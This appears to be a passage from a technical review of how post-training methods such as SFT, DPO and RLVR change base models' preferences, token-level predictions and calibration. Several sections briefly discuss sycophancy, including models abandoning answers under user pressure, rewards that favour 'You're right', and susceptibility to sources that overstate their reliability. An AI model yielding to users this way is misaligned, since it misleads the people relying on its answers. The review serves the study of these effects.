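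They also deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, which raised the share of violations to between 53% and 60%. They then trained each of these models on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which requires a larger gain before the gradient fades. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational requests, the length-adjusted win rate was 15% to 17% with DPO and 24% to 28% with CPO. With DPO, many pairs improved on the reference but stopped just short of the correct order, while CPO brought most of them into the correct order. The starting models and the data were the same, so the difference must come from the loss function.

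### Reversing a default by increasing the pressure

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) avoided the problem of long responses by training on a choice between two short answers. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable actions that express opposite poles of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each pole, then counted how often each copy chose its trained pole on new questions without being told which to favor. A model without this training scores 50% when averaged over both directions.

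The RLHF experiment used Llama 3.1 and varied the strength of optimization, s = 1/β. It calculated the expected reward over both answers exactly, so training did not depend on sampling the rewarded answer. The model favored the trained pole on 52% of questions at s = 5, 69% at s = 20 and 90% at s = 50. At higher s, the figure stayed between 86% and 96%. At s = 10, on four of the six values, both copies of the model ended up favoring the pole that the base model had favored, even though one copy had been rewarded for the opposite pole.

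The predicted tilt is s multiplied by the reward gap. The copy trained to accept hierarchy had a median reward gap of 0.42 and reversed the base model's preference from s = 50 but not at s = 20, so the necessary tilt was between 8 and 21. The copy trained to value competition and status had a gap of 0.08 and reversed the preference at s = 200 but not at s = 100, so its necessary tilt was between 8 and 16. These ranges overlap even though the values of s differ widely, as expected if training has to overcome a lead of a certain size. The second copy's failure to reverse the preference at s = 1,000 doesn't fit this explanation.

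The details call for caution because each setting was run only once, and at s = 10 the models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, so the measured preference reflects only that small share. But the models' free-form answers support the main trend. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the trained side, their average rose from 4.4 at s = 5 to 6.2 at s = 1,000.

At the highest strength, the trained pole won on most questions even when raters disagreed. With a 75/25 split in the preference labels, it won on 93% of questions, about as often as with unanimous labels. The reward model had learned to score the majority's choice higher on most questions. With a 55/45 split, the reward gaps were at most about 0.01, and the trained pole won on 70% of questions.

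DPO almost completely reversed GPT-4.1 mini's preferences at every strength the researchers tried, with β from 2 down to 0.05, but the same method corrected fewer than 10% of Pythia's wrong rankings. Two differences probably explain the contrast. One answer's lead over another tends to be smaller when the answers are short than when they are long. Also, every pair in the GPT-4.1 mini experiment favored the same value, so one general change in the model could satisfy them all, whereas the pairs in HH-RLHF have no such common direction.

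SFT toward one pole made Llama 3.1 choose the trained answer on essentially all questions, but it also damaged two other abilities. The share of questions on which the model could follow instructions to favor either pole fell from 88% to 0.9%, and the share on which it could identify which answer expressed which pole fell from 76% to 11%. A short round of training on identification alone raised both above 90%, while the model largely kept its new default. The knowledge was evidently still recoverable, but one-sided training had stopped the model from using it.

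### Values and opinions from stage to stage

These experiments start from whatever the base model favors. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead set the strength of the initial preference themselves. Using survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree, they fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures from 0% to 100% Democratic answers. After this training, the copies agreed with the Democratic majority on 0% to 99% of the questions. The researchers then trained each copy further on eleven new mixtures.

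A second round of SFT removed the preference, however strong it was. All eleven copies became balanced when the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data changed the copies' preferences only slightly, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced.

The mathematics predicts this without assuming any special resistance to change. SFT trains a model to reproduce the proportions in its data, so a 50/50 mixture produces a balanced model from any starting point. DPO shifts the reference model's preferences, and a 50/50 mixture implies no shift. For DPO to bring an answer from 99% down to 50%, about 61% of the data must favor the opposing answer if β is 0.1, and 91% if β is 0.5. A stronger initial preference therefore requires a larger opposing majority, as does a higher β.

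For some starting points, reinforcement learning with GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture. This is probably because the training signal is weak when nearly all sampled answers agree, not because of the optimum itself. Combining GRPO with DPO preserved even more of the initial preference. However, these preferences came from recent SFT on the same questions, so they may be easier to dislodge than preferences acquired over trillions of words of pretraining.

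Ordinary preference data may not oppose a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models through SFT and preference optimization, using 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. SFT changed the models' stances early and substantially. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

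Preference optimization on the standard UltraFeedback dataset then did much less. With DPO, no stance on the three topics reported moved by more than 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected responses expressing nearly the same values, which gave only a weak signal for changing them. When they built preference pairs whose values did differ, preference optimization changed the models' stances. They describe the effect of the standard data as minimal, but that is too strong for SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, which raised support for climate action by 27 points.

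Pretraining and post-training data can also agree. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances of documents in four pretraining datasets, one SFT dataset and one DPO dataset. On each policy issue, all six datasets leaned the same way overall. A model trained on such data could keep its political leanings through post-training because the post-training data favored the same side.

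Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it can also inherit that model's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on identical preference data and found that the two groups still rewarded different values. If the reward model and the assistant share a base model, some of the assistant's initial preferences may therefore earn higher rewards.

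In some models, a stage after SFT matters most. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that the pattern of which opinions a model gives up under pressure forms mainly during SFT and DPO in the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 models. In OLMo-2 32B most of it forms during RLVR, and in SmolLM3-3B, K2-Horizon and Apertus v1.5 it forms in the last stages of training.

### Training a model to weigh its own confidence

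Preference data can also reward a model for resisting contradiction in proportion to its confidence. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, gave models puzzles with two possible answers and a set of clues of known reliability. They chose puzzles where the clues made the better answer between 60% and 90% probable. Another source then contradicted the model's answer and stated its own accuracy. The model should switch only if the source's accuracy exceeds the probability of the original answer. For example, a source that is right 75% of the time should change an answer that is 70% probable but not one that is 80% probable.

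They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on examples that followed this rule. Averaged over three runs, the trained model switched at a reliability of about 75% when its original answer was 60% probable, and at 89% when that answer was 90% probable. It was too cautious at the lower end but close to the rule at the upper end. Training raised its share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. Another preference loss, IPO, did equally well, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 87% with DPO.

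SFT on the same correct responses reached only 50%, and the switching point didn't rise with the probability of the original answer. Imitating correct decisions was evidently not enough, at least with this amount of data. The result also held when no puzzle appeared with both a source worth following and one worth ignoring, so the model didn't need that direct contrast to learn the rule.

Other runs show how much the outcome depends on the labels. Yang and Yeung trained the model on preference data that favored resisting bare pressure and accepting testimony, but did not distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, the model went from never following a reliable source to following it 97% of the time, while its rejection rate for a source no better than a coin flip fell from 85% to zero. Before preference optimization, the model followed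 the reliable source 67% of the time and rejected the useless one 52% of the time, so the training removed a partial ability to tell them apart.

The successful version had a weakness too, since a source could manipulate it by exaggerating its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the source's claim, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, down from 46% before training.

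The experiment with these puzzles shows that preference training can make a model's behavior depend on its confidence. A finished model that yields only when it is unsure may have learned to do so, and we can't tell from that pattern alone whether its confident answers withstood an opposing reward. The puzzles don't test whether pretrained knowledge resists a flawed reward, because the model's confidence came from clues in the prompt and the labels explicitly rewarded it for using that confidence.

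### Prior, loss or early stopping

Early stopping best explains the low correction rate in the Pythia experiment. DPO had no finite optimum on pairs with a single recorded choice, and longer training did correct more of them. In the experiments of Dierking and colleagues, the balance between reward and penalty determined whether the base model's preferences survived. They survived in the low-strength runs, and early stopping cannot explain this because the stronger runs lasted just as long.

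In both cases, the prior affects only how far training has to move the model. It doesn't provide a fixed level of protection. SFT removed preferences of every strength that Liu and colleagues created, while DPO on balanced data left them almost unchanged. The loss function and the labels determine how far training is supposed to move the model, and the length of training determines how much of that distance it covers. A model's knowledge can increase the distance, but it doesn't determine the loss function, the labels or the length of training, so the same confident answer could survive one developer's preference training and reverse under another's.

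It is still unclear how far preference training would have to shift a model to reverse an answer it knows. Most of these experiments concern opinions, values or the relative probabilities of long replies, and a base model is presumably less certain about these than about a fact such as the capital of Australia.

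## Comparing base and tuned models token by token

A long reply combines hundreds of small choices, so a change in its total probability doesn't show which of them training changed. To find out, researchers can have either the base model or the tuned model write a response, then run both models over it and compare the probabilities they give to every candidate for the next token at each position.

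Both models are given the same preceding text, so a difference at the fiftieth token can't be a side effect of a different word at the tenth. But if the tuned model wrote that text, the comparison hides that the base model might never have produced it.

### Chat models

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. The chat model wrote each response by always picking its most probable token, and the researchers checked where that token ranked in the base model. It was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The rest were mostly words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In a response about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" was the first choice of both models. Two other pairs, whose tuned models had gone through SFT but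 not RLHF, gave similar results. The differences between base and tuned models were largest near the start of a response.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behavior without training. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three example answers in front of the user's question. With URIAL, base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their tuned counterparts on the paper's own benchmark.

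Ranks don't show how confident the base model was, since its top token can have a probability of 20% or 99.9%. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) therefore groups positions by the probability of that token. On grade-school math problems, at positions where Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 10%, the chat version ranked a different token first more than 90% of the time. Positions where the top token's probability was below 50% made up only 11% of the text, but they included over 80% of the cases where the chat model's choice fell outside the base model's top three. The remaining cases, fewer than a fifth, occurred where the base model gave one token a probability of 50% or more.

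They then had the base model write the response and inserted one word from a small chat model whenever the base model's most likely next word had a probability below a threshold of 30% or 40%. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, Llama 2 70B scored 33.8% alone, 57.9% with words from the 7B chat model, and 56.7% in its own chat version. Gemma 2 27B rose from 12.4% to 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for its tuned version. On these tasks, the base models gained most of the benefit of chat training without having any of their confident choices overridden. This is good evidence that post-training changes behavior mainly where the base model is uncertain, but the benchmarks reward correct answers, so they never required the models to go against what they knew.

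### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Most of the newer evidence concerns RLVR. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the most likely token. A fifth had an entropy above 0.67 nats, roughly that of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The high-entropy tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "wait", "suppose" and "because", while the low-entropy ones tended to finish a word or a formula.

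They then trained the 14B base model with DAPO and compared the most uncertain fifth of positions before and after training. The two sets overlapped by 87%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Entropy also changed most where it had started high. However, a model's answer can change even if its entropy doesn't. A model that switched from giving Canberra 99% probability to giving Sydney 99% would have the same entropy.

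Their training experiment provides stronger evidence. Qwen3-32B scored 63.5% on AIME 2024 when they computed updates from only the most uncertain fifth of tokens, compared with 55.8% when they used every token. The 8B model did about equally well either way, but much worse when trained on only the other four fifths. The useful training signal therefore comes mainly from uncertain tokens. The resulting changes can still affect the model's predictions at other tokens, because all of them depend on the same weights.

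In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe based on GRPO. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions at each position in the trained models' own AIME solutions. This divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 0.69 when they have no token in common. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the penalty can't be what keeps most positions unchanged.

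Meng and colleagues truncated the distributions before comparing them, which makes the models look more alike than they are. They kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 70%, because the models sampled from that set. If both models give the same token at least 70%, the divergence is exactly zero, even when one gives it 71% and the other 99.99%. The researchers repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and still found near-zero divergence at most positions, so the truncation doesn't explain the overall result.

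Where the distributions differed, training had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare changes may still matter, since they were more common in the stronger model.

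### Confident predictions that changed

The same study found an exception to the pattern that Wang and colleagues described. As expected, the base model was confident at most of the positions that stayed the same. The positions that changed substantially were mainly uncertain ones under SimpleRL, but under DAPO they included both confident and uncertain predictions.

DAPO and SimpleRL differ in several ways, so Meng and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that differed only in the upper clip. The clip stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it has grown by a certain factor, 1.2 in one copy and 1.28 in the other. The looser limit led to more large changes at positions where the base model had been confident. A token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% or 1.28% in one round, while a token at 90% never reaches either limit. The clip therefore mainly limits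 unlikely tokens, which must become more likely for a confident prediction to change.

So the survival of confident predictions depends partly on a training setting that developers choose for other reasons.

SFT changed far more positions than RLVR did. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model. Divergence rose throughout the response, and the tuned model more often favored tokens that the base model had considered very unlikely. In a separate comparison with the same amount of data and number of steps, SFT changed the weights 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did in the 32B model and 7 times as much in the 7B model.

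SFT's changes were nevertheless more concentrated at uncertain positions than DAPO's, perhaps partly because the base model is uncertain throughout text in another model's style. The source of the text also makes the methods harder to compare, because SFT trained the model to imitate a different model's writing while RLVR reinforced the model's own. Sparse change may come as much from training on self-written text as from rewards.

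### Swapping tokens between models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions account for the gain in accuracy. They had one model write a solution but took the token from the other model wherever the divergence between the two passed a threshold. The table gives results for AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Model writing the solution | Source of the swapped tokens | Swaps per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
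|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy or to remove that gain. On AIME 2025, 13 swaps per response raised the base model from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was responsible. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

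Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained from it with GRPO. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models differed in their first choice for the next token, they used the trained model's choice. These swaps made up 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, 90.5% of the way to the trained model's 19.3%.

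All of these solutions began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing only that first word on the base model recovered 35% of the gain. The later swaps added more than the opening did, and how much they helped depended on context. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

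One problem shows how much a single token can affect the rest of a solution. The task is to count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and these pairs fall into two families, one of 51 and one of 67. After a written solution had added these to get 118, the base model's most likely next token started a new heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". Once "Wait" was swapped in, the base model wrote most of a check for overlap, found one pair that belonged to both families, and corrected the total to 117.

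The base model never answered 117 in 16 attempts, while the trained model did so in 15 of 16. An answer can therefore go from absent to nearly certain even though training changed only a small fraction of the tokens leading to it. This limits what we can infer from any token-level result about whether the base model's behavior survives training. If the base model is unsure whether to check its work but sure of the total it would otherwise give, a change at the uncertain token also replaces the confident answer. A flawed reward could have the same effect, for example by making a model more likely to open with "You're right" when a user objects.

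### How much of the correlation is arithmetic?

The closest reported link between uncertainty and change comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*. Verma had Qwen3-14B continue 32 mathematics prompts for 64 tokens each, always picking the most probable token, and measured how much RLVR had changed the log-probability of each of these 2,048 tokens. The Spearman correlation between a token's entropy and the size of its change, which compares only their rank order, was 0.95. The more uncertain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the top 5% for half of it. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning edits almost only the tokens where the model was undecided. (The starting model already had a thinking mode, so it was probably not a base model in the strict sense.)

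Much of this pattern would appear even if training had no preference for uncertain tokens. Suppose that it lowers the log-odds of every chosen token by exactly 1, and that each token has a single rival:

| Probability before | Entropy | Change in log-odds | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | −1 | −0.62 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | −1 | −0.16 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | −1 | −0.017 |
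| 99.99% | 0.0015 bits | −1 | −0.00017 |

The log-probability of the 50% token changes about 3,600 times as much as that of the 99.99% token. The change is always larger for a more uncertain token, so the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and change would be exactly 1. If entropies were distributed as Wang and colleagues found, the more uncertain half of the tokens would account for about 99% of the total change.

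Real training shifts tokens unequally, but this needn't weaken the correlation much. For a confident token with probability p, the change in log-probability is roughly the shift in log-odds times 1−p. In Wang and colleagues' data, 1−p is about 0.001 for a typical token and about 0.4 for an uncertain one. Differences that large would mostly determine the ranking. If the shifts were normally distributed around zero and independent of entropy, the correlation would still be about 0.95, provided the natural logarithm of 1−p had a standard deviation of at least 3.4. The actual spread is probably wider. Verma's figures are therefore about what one would expect if the shifts in log-odds didn't depend on uncertainty.

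Divergence measures have the same weakness. For a small tilt t and two candidates, the KL divergence is about p(1−p)t²/2, which is 2,500 times smaller when p is 99.99% than when it is 50%. Zhang and colleagues compared positions in the tenth with the largest KL divergence against the rest, and found that the base model's entropy was higher at the high-divergence position in about 95% of pairs. When they marked the tenth of positions where the trained model lowered a token's log-probability most, or raised it least, the best confidence measure was right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They consider this second labeling noisy. Neither labeling measures log-odds, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

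Measuring the change in log-odds would separate an arithmetic effect from a real tendency for training to act on uncertain tokens. For each position, one would compute ln(p/(1−p)) for the same token under both models, take the difference, and plot its size against the starting model's entropy. Training acted more strongly on uncertain tokens only if the size of the change rises with entropy. As a control, one could shuffle the measured log-odds changes among the tokens, convert them back to log-probabilities, and recompute Verma's correlation of 0.95. Only the part of the correlation that disappears after shuffling would reflect where training acted. The calculation needs high numerical precision because small rounding errors in probabilities near 100% become large errors in log-odds.

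Policy-gradient updates slow down as a model nears certainty, which gives some reason to expect a rising plot. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derive this effect for single tokens. When the model samples a token with probability p, the token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) changes in proportion to 1−p. But according to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the gradient from tokens with a probability above 80% was still half as large as the full gradient.

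The finding that DAPO overrides confident predictions can't be an arithmetic artifact, because changing a confident prediction takes a large shift in log-odds. With two candidates and the 70% truncation that Meng and colleagues used, a token at 50% passes their divergence threshold of 0.1 after a shift of about 0.85. A token at 99% needs a shift of 3.7 against it, and one at 99.99% needs 8.4. DAPO must therefore have shifted the log-odds by several units at the confident positions that changed, more than many uncertain positions would need to pass the threshold.

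Verma's results also suggest that the log-probability measure misses important changes. Measured on 64-token continuations, training barely changed the confident tokens of the checkpoint behind the 0.95 correlation. But that checkpoint's AIME accuracy in thinking mode fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, even though the training didn't target that ability.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics, where the reward seldom penalizes a confident, correct step, so it doesn't test whether training on a flawed reward would change such steps.

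### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR produces solutions that the base model would almost never sample. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly doesn't. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but base models caught up when both had many attempts. Zhang and colleagues found the same for their 4B model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the trained model 61.4%. In Verma's smaller test, with 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the starting model solved 20 and the trained model 19.

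By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which RLVR builds solutions absent from the base model by first improving the simpler steps that make them up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the lack of training signal from problems the model never solves, and concludes that a curriculum can overcome it. The large gains from partial credit that Clay and colleagues reported fit this explanation. As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that standard RLVR, which rewards only the final answer, mainly makes existing solutions more frequent, while training that also rewards progress on easier steps can add new ones.

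Token-level comparisons show that training mostly picks from the base model's candidates, but they can't settle the dispute. If a solution depends on 38 choices and the base model would make each with a probability of 30%, it would make all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But many other sequences may lead to the same answer, so the base model's chance of solving the problem could be far higher. Zhang and colleagues' combined decoder, which used the trained model's tokens at only 4% of positions, solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, more than either model alone, though only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant.

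## Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration studies measure how sure a model is of its answers and how often answers given with that confidence are right, mostly on factual questions with short answers. Token comparisons show only where two models differ within a text. Many calibration studies compare a base model with its post-trained version, so they offer another way to check whether post-training mainly changes answers the base model was unsure of.

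### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to its answer. They can also ask the model to state a percentage, or ask it whether an answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true".

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, then answers another 100 with 95% confidence and gets 95 right. A reliability curve plots accuracy against confidence, and both groups lie on its diagonal. If the model gives the same answers after training, but with 83.5% and almost 100% confidence, both points fall below the diagonal because confidence exceeds accuracy by 23.5 points in the first group and about 5 in the second. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted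 by the number of answers in each group. In this example, it rises from 0 to about 0.14. With real data, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins, and the result depends somewhat on how they draw them.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In the example, 155 of the 200 answers are right, so a model that gave every answer 77.5% confidence would have an error of zero. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right.

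### Early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when the prompt listed the options by letter. In a brief side experiment, a version trained with RLHF was badly overconfident. Raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. Temperature divides the model's logits before they become probabilities, so with two options it divides the log-odds by the same amount. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

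OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also documented worse calibration after RLHF. Few developers have published such comparisons since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most recent evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with smaller, open-weight models.

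We can expect base models to be calibrated because the pretraining loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies in the text. DPO's loss lacks this property. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base, SFT and DPO versions of Mistral 7B, grouping answers by meaning rather than wording. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but this only encourages calibration on the example responses. If the people who wrote those responses nearly always knew the answer, the model may learn to sound just as sure about questions it can't answer.

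### Confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and counted the right and wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The error shares below are calculated from these counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
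|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

At this level, the base models were wrong about as often as their confidence implied. The tuned models also gave 1.7 to 3.6 times as many confident correct answers as the base models, so post-training raised confidence generally, not only on mistakes.

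The exact figures may be unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In the table used here, accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after post-training, but in a breakdown by dataset it rises by 9 to 15 points for four of the same models. Mistral's base version makes 97 confident errors in one table and 63 in another. Confident errors multiply after post-training in every table, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

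Chat templates, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, may account for part of the increase. Huang and colleagues tested three tuned models with and without them. Removing the template reduced confident errors from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B, and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The base versions made 63, 92 and 18, respectively. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase, but removing the template eliminated about half of Mistral's added errors, two thirds of Qwen's and 85% of LLaMA's. The base models also saw two worked examples in their prompts, while the tuned models without a template apparently saw none.

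Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to base and tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. With the same plain prompt, the average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. Adding the chat template raised the tuned models' error only to 0.22. The template probably matters less here than in Huang and colleagues' test because the model only has to choose a letter. In their test, the template could also change how the model phrased its answer.

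### The model's answer or the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed tuned models a question with an answer already filled in, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They put the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The gap was 16 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 by a stated percentage, and 27 by a verbal scale. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

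They repeated this for all four options of each question. Only one option could be right, so the confidences should have summed to 100%, but the average totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn and from 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's. Much of this confidence evidently reflects who seems to have given the answer rather than what the model knows. The higher totals in the assistant's turn don't necessarily contradict sycophancy, since a model could rate its own answer highly and still abandon it when a user objects.

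### Changes from stage to stage

Huang and colleagues also tracked the Tülu 3 models, which start from Llama 3.1 8B, through each stage of post-training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what appear to be the same three tuned models on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Average lead of the likeliest first token | Calibration error on MedMCQA |
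|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 1.26 | – |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 1.47 | 0.149 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 1.78 | 0.251 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 2.02 | 0.252 |

Both studies find a substantial increase from DPO. They differ on RLVR, which added confident errors on the factual questions but left calibration on the medical ones almost unchanged. The gap between the most likely first token and the second most likely grew by 60% in total. Yao et al. also found larger gaps after post-training in a study of how models respond to user pressure.

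In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues kept training a tuned Mistral 7B with DPO on the same data. The model made 1,630 confident errors after one pass and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They then capped the gain that DPO rewards, setting a lower cap where the reference model was more uncertain. After eight passes, this version made 1,559 confident errors and its accuracy was still 47.6%. The comparison suggests DPO's lack of a finite optimum contributes to overconfidence, at least when training runs unusually long.

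### When post-training improves calibration

Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, using many measures of uncertainty. On 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, calibration worsened on many measures. When the models gave free-form answers to the same questions, it improved on some measures, even though tuning lowered accuracy in this format.

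*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than their base versions under all three ways of measuring confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse for two Qwen3 models. Since both studies tested Qwen3 models, the disagreement probably comes from the prompts, the questions or how each study measured confidence.

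*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities it assigned to its answers, even after the researchers adjusted the temperature. A model with overconfident answer probabilities may therefore still have information about which of its answers are likely to be correct.

### Sharpening and tilting

Two changes to a model can make it overconfident. Sharpening multiplies every log-odds by the same factor, as lowering the temperature does. Tilting adds to the log-odds, as a reward does at the optimum of RLHF. The table shows the effect of both on an answer with only one alternative.

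| Probability before | Sharpening by a factor of 4 | Tilt of 2 toward the answer | Tilt of 2 against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.5% | 83% | 8% |
| 60% | 83.5% | 92% | 17% |
| 95% | 99.999% | 99.3% | 72% |

Sharpening multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, which can't change their sign, so the model's favored answer stays the same. If the model always gives that answer, its accuracy also stays the same. A large enough tilt can change both the favored answer and the accuracy.

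Preference optimization can produce sharpening if the reward depends on the reference model's probabilities. RLHF's optimum is proportional to P(y)·e^(s·r(y)), where P(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, r(y) is the reward, and s scales the reward. If s·r(y) equals 3·ln P(y), this becomes P(y)⁴, which is sharpening by a factor of 4. A reward model could come close to this if it gave more plausible answers higher scores and its estimates of plausibility matched the assistant's.

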